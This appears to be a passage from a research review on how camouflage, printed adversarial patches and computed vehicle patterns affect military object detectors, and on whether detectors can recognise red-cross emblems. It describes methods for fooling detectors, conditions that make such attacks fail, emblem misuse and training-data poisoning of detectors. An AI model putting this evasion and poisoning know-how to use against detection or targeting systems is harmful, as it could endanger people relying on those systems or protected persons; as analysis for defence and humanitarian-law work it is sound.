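A third experiment used a 59-second film of a person walking through a Dutch forest in a standard woodland uniform and green helmet. The detector found the person in the great majority of frames, but crouching or standing partly behind a tree lowered the score considerably. Across 14 of the frames, the detector's score had a correlation of 0.58 with human conspicuity. Its correlation with search time was only −0.30 and not statistically significant, probably because people always found the person within about three quarters of a second.

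An earlier conference paper, *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks* (Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet, 2022), also reported close agreement between YOLO and people. The 2025 article includes part of that work, so the two are not independent confirmation. Neither establishes how newer or larger detectors would do, though Van der Burg and colleagues mention that several newer versions of YOLO handle camouflage or partly hidden people better.

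### Vehicles under branches, nets and covers

The clearest figures for vehicles come from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (September 2026), in which Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector called GroundingDINO on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types, including the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks. Some vehicles carried branches or other foliage, some were under nets, and others had multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor as well as from the eye.

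"Without camouflage" here means without such added material. The vehicles probably still had their usual military paint, possibly including three-colour patterns, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that paint.

Stein and colleagues also trained the detector on altered copies of the photographs. In one set, black bars covered 20 to 40% of each picture, and in another, an image generator added camouflage. The table gives mean average precision in per cent, averaged over overlap requirements from 50 to 95%.

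| Test photographs | Number | Ordinary training | With black bars | With generated camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 69 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| All camouflaged | 303 | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |

The main difficulty behind the fall from 86.6% to 56.8% was telling the vehicle types apart, because six of the seven have a similar hull, turret, barrel and tracks. A Leopard 2 labelled as an M1A2 counts as an error even though the operator still sees a box around a tank, so the fall does not mean that the detector missed 30% of the vehicles. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and Stein and colleagues say that the vehicles generally remained easy to see.

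How much this matters depends on the task. Pierson notes that analysts often only need to know an object is a tank, while targeting may require them to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90. She adds that developers have to keep updating these finer labels as armies introduce new vehicle variants and camouflage techniques.

The black bars look nothing like camouflage, so training with them only helps the detector cope when parts of a vehicle are hidden. This recovered 4.5 points for foliage and 8.1 for netting, so some of the loss probably came from hidden parts rather than unfamiliar colours. Training with generated camouflage recovered 20.1 and 14.4 points, which suggests that the appearance of leaves and nets mattered as well.

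Multi-spectral covers are the closest of the three to a change of paint, because they alter the surface but leave most of the outline visible. They also caused the smallest loss, about 11 points. Neither training with black bars nor training with the generated camouflage in the table reduced this loss. Both scored slightly lower than ordinary training, but their scores varied enough between training runs that this may be chance. The generated camouflage probably did not help because the image generator reproduced such covers poorly. Stein and colleagues then retrained the generator on 14 photographs of real covers. The detector scored 76.5% when the new pictures made up a quarter of its training images and 79.8% when they made up half. The second score is 4.4 points above ordinary training.

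Even the 11-point loss may partly reflect differences other than colour. The figure for vehicles with these covers comes from only four types of vehicle, while the figure without camouflage comes from all seven. The covers also hide some of the wheels and barrel. The photographs came from the web, so the camouflaged and uncamouflaged vehicles differed in background, viewpoint and light. All the results come from a single detector, and another design might lose more or less.

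### Project Maven in the snow

Project Maven, a US military programme launched in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. According to a 2024 Bloomberg report summarised by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow.

These numbers are hard to interpret because they could be either recall or precision, and the summary gives no sample size, image resolution or false alarm rate. But a fall by half is large enough to suggest a real problem.

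Paint probably wasn't the problem. Green vehicle paint reflects about 7% of visible light and fresh snow more than 80%, so a green tank usually stands out much more against snow than against a dark hedge. Contrast alone should have made the tank easier to find. But snow can cover a tank, a crew may add white paint or sheets, and winter brings low light and cloud. Nobody can separate these effects without knowing how the tanks looked.

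A simpler explanation is that the software had been trained on too few pictures of tanks in snow. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson, who reports on Maven for Bloomberg, says that the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in the early months of the war. The Americans then gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained, sometimes overnight, after which the software began to find things in the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. This is distribution shift caused by a new background and perhaps by a new type of target, and the paint on the tanks may have played no part.

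The 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest, but no comparable public figures seem to have replaced them. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". In May 2025, the agency's director said that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). But a targeting cell could work faster without the software recognising any more camouflaged tanks, because Maven now combines about 179 streams of data, according to Manson.

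Manson also says that automatic target recognition on US drones has not yet succeeded, although algorithms derived from Maven could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She blames late deliveries, disputes between organisations and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone. This doesn't show that camouflage was the cause. She does report, however, that Maven has spotted people in drone video whom human viewers had missed.

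### Separating colour from distance and cover

Most of these results mix the effect of colour with that of other factors. The table compares how well each test separates them. It includes Clark's field test of SPOTR, drone software that found people at greater distances on gravel than in scrub.

| Test | Clothing or surface | Size in the image | Hidden parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Burg and colleagues, pasted figure | changed on its own | results given by height | none |
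| Van der Burg and colleagues, film | always the same | changed with pose and place | sometimes |
| Stein and colleagues | changed by adding material | mostly close-up, not matched | many, with foliage and nets |
| Clark | not varied | changed with distance | some, in scrub |
| Maven, 2024 report | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Only the pasted figure isolates the effect of colour, but it is less realistic because the man always faced the camera in the same pose and cast no shadow. The film is more realistic, but when the man's score fell, the cause could have been a crouch, a tree or a darker patch of forest.

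Distance affects detection mainly by reducing the number of pixels on the target. For a camera with a 60-degree view and an image 1,000 pixels wide, a person 1.8 metres tall is about 60 pixels high at 26 metres and 40 pixels high at 39 metres. If the image is 6,000 pixels wide, the same person is 40 pixels high at about 234 metres. Van der Burg and colleagues shrank their photographs from 6,000 pixels to 1,000 to make processing faster. If a camouflage test gives only a distance in metres, without the lens and resolution, its results can't be applied to another camera.

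Resolution also changes how camouflage looks. When a patch of colour is smaller than a pixel, the camera averages it with its neighbours, so a brown and green pattern becomes a single shade. Consistent with this, the fractal suits scored about the same as the plain ones at greater distances. At those distances, how well the shade matches the background may matter more than the pattern.

The city result for plain suits gives a rough idea of the effect of colour alone. If the averages of 0.93 and 0.84 are treated as single scores, they differ by about 0.9 in log-odds. The same drop would lower a nearby figure's score only from 0.95 to about 0.88, but it would lower a score of 0.60 to 0.37, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss the figure. The estimate comes from one man, one street scene and a small detector, and it may not apply to rifles, which cover far fewer pixels than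 a person.

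## Do patterns designed to mislead detectors work outside the laboratory?

In simulation, a computed pattern can hide a car from a detector almost completely. Printed patterns have been much less reliable. They greatly lowered the detector's scores in one test on full-size cars and had no visible effect in another.

Designers of adversarial patterns, unlike designers of ordinary camouflage, use a program that adjusts the pattern in response to a detector's output, so as to lower the detector's score. The pattern exploits features the detector learned in training, which may mean nothing to a person, so it can be conspicuous and still work. Some designers also try to make the pattern blend in. The method in *VFACamou* (2026), for example, also shifts a pattern's colours towards those of the surroundings. Adversarial patterns can cover a whole vehicle or just a printed sheet, usually called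 a patch.

### Simulated cars and scale models

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, computed a pattern for an Audi E-Tron in a driving simulator to mislead the YOLOv3 detector. They viewed the car from all sides and at eight camera angles, from ground level to 60 degrees above. The detector's average precision fell from 90.2% with normal paint to 2.2% with the pattern. It stayed below 6% in all five weather and lighting conditions and below 4% at every distance from 5 to 15 metres.

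They also tested five detectors that had played no part in the design. The table gives average precision in per cent.

| Detector | Normal paint | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used for the design) | 90 | 2 |
| DETR | 98 | 6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96 | 15 |
| YOLOX | 95 | 23 |
| Mask R-CNN | 98 | 28 |
| PVT | 90 | 28 |

This is good evidence that a pattern can mislead a detector its designer has not seen. But all six detectors were trained on the same photographs, the COCO dataset, so they may share weaknesses that a military detector trained on other images doesn't have.

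*ALLUDE* (2026) reports an even larger effect. One fixed pattern reduced mean average precision to zero in nine simulated weather conditions, but only for DETR, the detector it was computed for. The car was again an Audi E-Tron. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) used the E-Tron to allow comparison with earlier studies, and its researchers also covered a full-size Audi in a printed pattern. Much of the evidence therefore comes from tests on the shape of one civilian car.

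Liang and colleagues tested the pattern physically by printing it on 1:24 models of the car, about 20 centimetres long, and found these conditions harder than the simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its patterns also transfer to the physical world. The patterns are styled to match the surroundings, so that they mislead detectors and are less noticeable to people. But the method edits flat images and does not explicitly model the vehicle's shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint.

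A computed pattern could use ordinary military colours. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to a fixed camouflage palette, but does not claim that they would hide anyone in the real world. If they did, a detector could find one vehicle much more easily than another painted in the same colours, depending on how the patches were arranged.

### The 40.4% figure

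*The race to robustness* (Farlow, Garratt and colleagues, 2023), also from UNSW in Canberra, reports that altering small regions of an image lowered a model's confidence by 40.4% on average. The paper discusses object detection and urban camouflage, but the three networks tested (MobileNetV2, NasNetMobile and DenseNet169) are classifiers. The alterations were digital and were never printed or photographed. A program changed one to four circular areas, each 2 to 18 pixels across, in ImageNet pictures of subjects such as cars, tanks, ships and animals.

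The 40.4% drop appears to be in percentage points, because the published results imply an average confidence of about 87% before the changes. A fall to about 47% doesn't necessarily change the predicted class, since the correct class could still score highest. The drop also varied greatly between images, with a standard deviation of 23.8 points.

Two findings support the case for concern. The circles were designed using MobileNetV2 but also lowered confidence in other networks, by 50.0 points in DenseNet169 and 25.0 in NasNetMobile, compared with 46.1 in MobileNetV2. Circles filled with what Farlow and colleagues describe as random noise still lowered confidence by 21.1 points on average, which suggests that these networks were fragile even without a computed pattern.

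Farlow and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle from any angle. A computed surface can therefore make a harmless object register as a weapon, as well as hide a real weapon, at least for a classifier.

### Printed patterns in front of real cameras

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared printed and digital versions of a patch designed to suppress YOLOv3's detections. They placed the patch in an indoor scene near a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. When they changed the hue of the light with a coloured lamp, mean average precision was 0.40 with the printed patch. When they imitated the same change digitally, it was 0.14, about 64% lower, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's effect under that light. This is the largest gap they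 report, and it comes from one room and one set of objects.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) also reports that patches had less effect when printed. YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with digital patches and 0.88 with the same patches printed. An object with any of these scores would still be displayed at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

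Patches designed to mislead detectors failed in an outdoor test by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone in the Mojave Desert, mostly from about 120 metres up. They tried four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. A patch did work when they inserted it digitally into the desert footage.

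However, the patches were poorly matched to the task. One was 160 pixels wide and computed on satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, so it represented a square 48 metres across. The printed version was 40 times smaller. In a digital test, resizing a patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect. Hartnett and colleagues used random changes of size in making only one patch, and they trained their detectors with limited resources. Their result is strong evidence that a patch made without regard to scale will fail, but weaker evidence that a careful attacker's patch would.

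Woo and Lee (2026) had more success in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead views of cars, using patterns designed to allow for changes in size and rotation. They put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars. From about 40 metres up, the detector's average score for a car with a sheet on its roof was 20 to 34% of its score for a bare car. From a drone at about 60 metres, the figure was 21% in one test in the shade, but 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun. Their table of physical results cites an earlier publication, so the filming may predate 2026.

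These ratios don't measure how many cars were missed, and part of the fall may come simply from covering the roof. In the digital version of the experiment, the computed roof patch lowered mean average precision from 56.2% to 6.0%, but a random patch of the same size lowered it to 20.0%, nearly three quarters as large a drop.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared each computed patch with an uncomputed one of the same size to isolate the effect of the pattern. In simulated drone images, the computed patches made four detectors lose between 2.9 and 6.8% of vehicles. The uncomputed patches accounted for between half and nine tenths of that loss, and the computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points.

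Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances that imitated drone altitudes. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range succeeded. If the attempts were independent and each had probability *p* of success, the chance of 21 failures would be (1 − *p*)^21, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.133. The test therefore makes success rates above about 13% unlikely, but it cannot rule out the simulated rate of 12.1% that they compare it with. They also warn against applying this upper limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

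### A pattern that gives the vehicle away

Van Etten (2022) raises a different objection in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, that a pattern might fool one detector but be easy for another to find. He made 24 patches and overlaid them digitally on buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone photographs. The patches did hide vehicles. His vehicle detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.55 to an average of 0.38.

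He then trained a second detector to find patches, using ten of the 24 as examples. Its average F1 score was 0.68, 24% higher than the first detector's score for vehicles without patches. An army that ran both detectors would often find the patch and could infer that a vehicle was under it.

This defence was weak against two black-and-white patches, on which the second detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suggests that they differed too much from the mostly coloured patches it was trained on. One of them also reduced the vehicle detector's score to 0.25, so that patch was both effective and hard to detect. Van Etten printed none of the patches, so his study shows how a defender might respond to a pattern, but not whether the pattern would work outdoors.

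### Distance, angle, light, printing and the choice of detector

Distance blurs a pattern, because the camera averages away detail smaller than a pixel. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues tested a patch against a segmentation model, which gives every pixel a class. With the camera looking almost straight down, the patch's success rate was 69.1% at 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found the same trend at short range with 30 printed patches, as average precision rose from 60% at the closest distance to 85% at 9 metres. Distance can also help the attacker, because a vehicle becomes harder to detect. In the scale-model test by Liang and colleagues, average precision fell as the camera moved away.

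The camera's angle also affects whether these patterns work. The patch in the segmentation test succeeded 28.9% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight down, and never beyond 60 degrees. A pattern that covers the whole car is visible from more directions, but Liang and colleagues found it least effective from ground level, where the bare tyres were visible. A pattern on a rifle would have the same problem, because the soldier's hands and posture would still be visible.

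Bright light can wash a pattern out. The patch used by Schack and colleagues stopped working when the camera overexposed the scene, though dimmer light made little difference. The roof sheets in the car park were less effective in the sun than in the shade, which fits this explanation. The patch used by Schack and colleagues also failed under blue to violet light.

Printing a pattern changes its colours. In an appendix to *Breaking the Illusion*, a photograph of a printed patch shows less saturated colours than the original. A designer can allow for this by using only colours that a given printer can reproduce. When Shrestha and colleagues did so, the patches became more effective against some models and less effective against others.

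The last factor is how well the designer knows the detector. *APRICOT* (2019), an early collection of photographs of printed patches, found that fooling a detector was especially hard when the designer had no access to it. Liang and colleagues show that, in simulation, newer whole-vehicle patterns transfer much better to other detectors. An attacker in a war would seldom have a copy of the enemy's detector, and the enemy could retrain it without the attacker knowing.

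A pattern also has to work in more than one picture. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate patch for each of 24 simulated images, and every patch misled the segmentation model on its own image. A single printable patch for all vehicles and altitudes succeeded on only 42% of the same images. An attack that works on one photograph can therefore be far less reliable on a moving vehicle.

### Tyres on bombers and painted ships

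In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres laid across Russian bombers at Engels air base. Observers first suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings made it hard for many computer vision models to identify it as a plane. Moore worked with such systems, so her statement is informed, but she gave no detection rates, and no published measurement seems to exist.

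Russia also painted the bows and sterns of some Black Sea warships dark in 2023, apparently to make them look shorter. There seem to be no public figures for the effect on automated recognition either. The ships were still hit, but this is weak evidence about whether the paint worked, because an attacker can also find a ship by radar, by its known berth or through a human operator watching video.

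Neither the tyres nor the dark paint is known to have involved a computed pattern. Tyres hide part of a wing and add round shapes that are rare in training images of aircraft, so they are more like the branches and nets on tanks than an adversarial patch. Dark paint at both ends of a ship is closer to ordinary camouflage.

### What this means for ordinary paint

A program that computes a misleading pattern makes thousands of small changes, guided by how a particular detector responds, while a soldier who sprays a rifle tan has no such guide. A detector's failure on a computed pattern is therefore no evidence that it would fail on tan paint.

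A detector that is unaffected by printed patches could still miss rifles in a colour that was rare in its training images. Computed patterns often fail outdoors because distance blurs their detail and sunlight alters their colours. A rifle painted one flat colour has no fine detail to blur, and tan still looks lighter than black from 100 metres away.

Patches that weren't computed to mislead a detector are more relevant to this question, because they show the effect of an unfamiliar surface by itself. A random patch caused most of the loss in Woo and Lee's digital test. In digital tests by Hartnett and colleagues, a large random patch lowered one detector's mean average precision from 0.45 to 0.27 but left another's unchanged at 0.71. These figures can't be applied directly to rifles, because random patches are much busier than a coat of paint and can hide part of the object. But they suggest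 that an unfamiliar surface can impair one detector without affecting another, even when nobody designed it to mislead either.

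## Can a detector recognise a red cross, and what if its colours are subdued?

A detector can very probably learn to find a clean red cross at close range, because the design is simple and photographs of it are common. Its performance in the field is unknown. A limited search in October 2026 found no public test of any detector on protective emblems, in normal or subdued colours. The evidence consists of calculations, published proposals and claims by one vendor.

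### Why an emblem differs from a weapon

Armies use some types of vehicle for both combat and medical work, and the emblem may be the only visible difference. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) shows two British FV434 armoured vehicles, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics, that look almost the same apart from a few small emblems. A detector that identified vehicles by their hulls would give both the same label.

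An emblem, unlike a rifle, loses its meaning when its colours change. In much of Europe a green cross marks a pharmacy, and a white cross on red is the Swiss flag. People also confuse the Swiss flag with the red cross, and *Swiss flag or Red Cross emblem* includes a photograph of a new emergency room in Colorado with the Swiss flag at its entrance. If the people who label training images make the same mistake, the detector will learn it.

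Some crosses mark combat vehicles. The German armed forces use a black cross with a white outline as their national marking, and Ukrainian troops painted white crosses on their vehicles during the Kharkiv offensive of 2022. A detector that ignored colour might label these vehicles as medical.

Training that makes a detector less dependent on a rifle's colour can make it worse at finding emblems. Suppose a cross is red, with RGB values of 200, 20 and 30, and the training software shifts the image's hues by a third of the colour wheel. The cross becomes green, with values of 30, 200 and 20, but keeps the label "red cross". After enough such examples, the detector will classify green pharmacy crosses as emblems. Greyscale training has a similar effect, because this red has the same brightness, about 75, as a dark green with values of 20, 110 and 40. The Swiss flag remains distinguishable in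 greyscale because its cross is lighter than its background. A developer can avoid the problem by recolouring only the rifles in the training images and keeping the emblems within a realistic range of reds.

Shape can mislead a detector as well. The flag of England is also a red cross on white, though its bars reach the edges. The red crystal, a red square frame on one corner, resembles the hazard labels on chemical drums. The red cross also has no single exact form. *Conceive, standardize, integrate* (D'Cunha, 2024) explains that its founders chose a simple design partly so that people could reproduce it quickly with whatever they had. A medic can make one from a bedsheet and a tin of paint, so a detector has to tolerate crooked bars and odd proportions.

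After finding an emblem, the software also has to determine what it belongs to. If a tank stands in front of a hospital tent, the box around the cross on the tent may lie inside the box around the tank, so the software could wrongly assign the cross to the tank. Similarly, a red cross on a soldier's first-aid pouch doesn't mean that his vehicle is an ambulance.

### How many pixels an emblem fills

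The width of an emblem in the image depends on its real width *s*, its distance *d*, the camera's horizontal field of view *θ* and the width of the image in pixels, *N*:

pixels across = *N* · *s* / (2 · *d* · tan(*θ*/2))

The Geneva Conventions set no size for the emblem. The badge on French civilian ambulances is a realistic guide to the size of a vehicle marking, although it is not the protective emblem. According to ARS Corse, Corsica's regional health agency, the badge has a radius of 20 to 25 centimetres, so it is at most half a metre across. A camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip about 115 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers 6 centimetres, and an emblem half a metre across is about 8 pixels wide.

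The table gives the width in pixels of three sizes of emblem, seen straight on by the same camera in a wide view and zoomed in.

| Emblem | Distance | 60-degree view | 5-degree view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armband, 10 cm | 50 m | 3 | 44 |
| Armband, 10 cm | 500 m | 0.3 | 4 |
| Vehicle, 50 cm | 100 m | 8 | 110 |
| Vehicle, 50 cm | 1,000 m | 0.8 | 11 |
| Hospital roof, 5 m | 1,000 m | 8 | 110 |

The emblem can be drawn as a grid of 5 by 5 squares, with five red squares forming the cross and a white margin one square wide. If the emblem is 5 pixels across, each arm of the cross is one pixel wide, and the cross shows up only if the pixels line up with the squares. At 10 pixels across, each arm is 2 pixels wide, which is a reasonable minimum for showing a cross at all. The half-metre emblem is 10 pixels across at 83 metres in the wide view and at about 1.1 kilometres in the zoomed view. For the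 armband, the distances are 17 and 220 metres. Blur and video compression shorten all these distances.

From further away, the camera blends the red with the white around it. Red fills only a fifth of the imagined grid, so the cross becomes a very pale pink spot that is hard to tell from plain white.

A detector can find a truck long before it can find the cross on its side. A detector that needs 20 pixels to find a 6-metre truck can find it from about 500 metres in the wide view, but the emblem doesn't reach 10 pixels until 83 metres. A drone approaching at 20 metres per second takes about 21 seconds to get from the first distance to the second, and throughout that time the operator's screen may show a confident "truck" label and no emblem.

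Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it. Reducing it from 1,920 pixels to 640 leaves the emblem less than 3 pixels wide at 100 metres. The software can instead process the full image in overlapping pieces, but this takes more computing power. Hinck and colleagues point out that drones and missiles have little to spare. Zooming in also helps, but a 5-degree view covers less than 9 metres across at 100 metres. It would be sensible to find the truck in the wide view, then zoom in to look for an emblem before anyone decides to attack.

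### Dirt, folds, angle and light

Dirt lowers the contrast between the red cross and its white background. If an even film of brown dust hides half the surface, the difference between red and white falls by about half, and the white turns beige. Mud spreads less evenly, and a splash across one arm can leave a shape that looks more like a T than a cross.

Folds and curves in the fabric change the emblem's apparent shape. A flag on a windless day hangs in a narrow strip that may show the upright bar and hide the crossbar. An armband curves around the arm, which makes the emblem look narrower. On an arm 30 centimetres around, a 10-centimetre emblem looks about 8 centimetres wide when it faces the camera, and less than 2.5 centimetres wide when the medic turns by 90 degrees. The emblem should be worn on the left arm, so a camera on the medic's right may not capture it at all.

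Because the emblem is flat, the viewing angle matters more than it does for a rifle or a truck. A cross on the side of an ambulance appears half its height to a drone looking down at 60 degrees, and a drone directly overhead can't see it. A cross on the roof is hardly visible from the ground. This is a practical reason for the treaty's advice to make emblems visible from as many directions as possible.

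Coloured light can remove the difference between red and other colours. Soldiers often use red torches to protect their night vision. White cloth and red cloth both reflect red light, so a cross that is obvious in daylight may vanish in the beam. Under the almost pure yellow light of old sodium street lamps, red paint looks dark, and a camera can't tell it from black or dark green. In these cases the information is missing from the image, and further training cannot restore it.

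### Thermal cameras and other sensors

Hinck and colleagues write that the ordinary emblem is visible only in the visual spectrum. This is slightly overstated for near infrared, because a black primer under the red paint can keep the cross visible there. It is usually right for thermal cameras, because most paints emit heat about equally well whatever their colour, so a red cross and its white background look the same when they are at the same temperature.

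Sunlight can change this temporarily, because red paint absorbs more of it than white paint does. The cross may then become slightly warmer than its background and appear faintly in the thermal image. That difference fades after dark, when operators depend most on thermal cameras. Metal foil gives off much less heat than paint, so a cross made of foil tape should stand out better at night. There appear to be no public tests of how well a detector would find one.

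A painted emblem would not affect how some weapons choose targets, even in perfect conditions. Hinck and colleagues describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches an area with a radius of about 150 metres using infrared and millimetre-wave sensors. Without an operator confirming the choice, it attacks an object that meets two of three criteria (shape, material and temperature), none of which a painted cross changes.

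### Subdued emblems

A subdued emblem, such as a black cross on olive cloth, gives a detector much less contrast than a red cross on white. If the black and olive match the US Army's black and green vehicle paints, their brightness in a photograph differs by about 23. Pure white and the red described above differ by 235 in the green channel, about ten times as much. Haze or shade can reduce the smaller difference until noise hides it, so the emblem may disappear at distances where it would still cover enough pixels to be detected.

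A detector trained only on red and white emblems may also miss a dark cross because the colours are unfamiliar, even when the cross is large and sharp. Testing it on a close-up photograph helps to distinguish this problem from weak contrast. If the detector misses the subdued emblem there too, more training images of such emblems should help. If it misses the emblem only at a distance, a better camera may help more.

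At night, a subdued emblem could instead be easier to detect than a red cross. If its pigments are like those in the Army's vehicle paints, it could look dark on a light ground to a night-vision camera, while a red cross without black primer might hardly show up. Dyes in cloth vary, so someone would have to test this with real patches.

It is less clear how the detector should label a subdued emblem, which the treaties don't include. If a developer labels both red and subdued emblems as "red cross", the detector learns to accept dark crosses in general as red crosses, including the German national marking. A separate class for subdued emblems, such as "possible medical marking", would avoid this. It would warn the operator to look more closely without implying anything about the emblem's legal status. Other dark crosses would still cause false alarms, but the operator would know that this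 class was less reliable.

### Proposals and vendor claims

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed "minimally-just autonomy", in which AI would prevent attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who signal surrender. Galliott also argues that fears about speculative AI have held back improvements that would make today's weapons comply better with the law.

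The proposal is attractive because software that can only stop an attack does limited harm when it fails. If it misses an emblem, the weapon acts as it would have without the software, and a false detection only lets a lawful target escape. Even a mediocre detector could therefore save lives. One with 60% recall would stop six out of ten mistaken attacks on marked medical units.

But this assumes that the army doesn't attack more freely because it trusts the software. With the same recall, the benefit disappears if the weapon begins two and a half times as many mistaken attacks. This is a realistic concern because, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have so far generally used autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, but the limits on where these weapons may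 be used and what they may target are loosening.

The best-known product of this kind is Athena AI, the software in the Canberra pilot study. In *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets* (Bradley, 2021), its founder, Stephen Bornstein, says the concept came from a paper by Scholz. He lists "That person's got a Red Cross" among the software's outputs and says it checks one network's result against another's. This vendor's description includes no recall, range or false alarm rate, and it doesn't mention subdued colours. Even with this check, two networks trained on the same red and white emblems could both miss the same dark one.

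Bornstein later told Inside Unmanned Systems, in *Eyes at the Edge*, that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group had assessed Athena in a targeting exercise with civilians and protected persons. He said the software led to faster and more lawful decisions, but he gave no numbers and didn't say whether anyone in the exercise wore an emblem. The software may have helped by pointing out civilians or weapons rather than emblems.

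Crosby, writing for the trade site DroneLife, reports that at night Athena's software on the Teal 2 drone can identify weapons, poses and the light sticks that soldiers carry to identify themselves to their own side. Light sticks are bright by design, so this claim is little evidence of whether the software can recognise a painted cross.

Public image collections are of limited help in training a detector to recognise protective emblems. COCO has a class for stop signs but none for the emblems. ImageNet has a class for ambulances, but this teaches a model to recognise a type of vehicle rather than the emblem. Emblems also appear to be absent from military collections, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. Newer detectors such as GroundingDINO accept written descriptions, so a user could ask for "a red cross on a white square" without a special class. This should work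 on clear pictures but may not work on small or dirty emblems.

A lack of photographs is easier to remedy for emblems than for most objects. Because an emblem is flat, software can paste it onto pictures of vehicles and tents, then bend, dirty and shrink it. Hinck and colleagues recommend training data from real videos, films and video games, with equal shares of day and night and a wide range of weather, altitudes and resolutions. Their model is traffic sign recognition, which shows that networks can learn flat, coloured symbols. But road signs are easier to recognise than emblems seen from a drone, because they have standard sizes and colours, don't fold, and face the driver at short range.

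### An emblem for radio and radar

Hinck and colleagues also propose adding a "cross-frequency" emblem that a weapon could receive as a signal. They had set out the idea a year earlier in Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*. For a hospital, it would work as follows:

1. The hospital constantly broadcasts a radar signal with its position and a secure code.
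2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses GPS to work out its own position relative to the hospital.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered there and whether the code is genuine.
4. It sends a radio request to an electronic tag at the hospital.
5. If the tag replies, the weapon abandons the attack and steers away.

The signal doesn't depend on the hospital's paint, so dirt, darkness and subdued colours wouldn't matter. It might also give people up to 30 seconds' warning of a missile. Hinck and colleagues suggest building field hospitals in the shape of a cross, so that a missile that navigates by comparing the terrain with a stored map could recognise them.

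The 2024 article contains no experiment on any of this. It gives approximate ranges for different signals, such as 1 to 100 kilometres for radar and about 100 metres for visible signs and symbols. The figure for signs roughly fits the half-metre emblem in a wide view, though the article doesn't specify an emblem size or camera.

Mobile units are harder to protect, because a moving ambulance has no fixed position to record in a database and a strong transmitter would reveal where it is. Hinck and colleagues therefore suggest short-range tags for armoured ambulances. For people on foot, they consider tagging every handheld weapon in the world, so that a system would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would require every manufacturer and army to cooperate, and a fighter who removed the tag from his rifle would appear to be a civilian.

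D'Cunha, a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains that the organisation's digital emblem would identify the digital assets of medical services and certain humanitarian operations, to protect them from cyber operations. A hospital's server could carry it, but the building would still need a painted cross. The digital emblem would not help a drone recognise an ambulance with subdued markings, because the drone's camera cannot read it.

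### Fighters who misuse the emblem

If weapons hold fire whenever they detect a red cross, fighters have a reason to paint one on an ammunition truck. The law forbids this, but painting a cross costs little, and even a detector that recognises the cross perfectly can't determine whether the truck is entitled to the emblem. Hinck and colleagues think an electronic emblem would be more tempting to misuse, because a false signal could disable a weapon automatically. Having a human review the case would only partly solve the problem, because the delay would give the defenders time to shoot the weapon down.

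A fighter might be able to make a detector report a red cross by displaying a computed pattern that means nothing to people, although such patterns have often failed outdoors when printed. An attacker who can tamper with the training data could also make the detector accept a chosen sign as an emblem or ignore real emblems.

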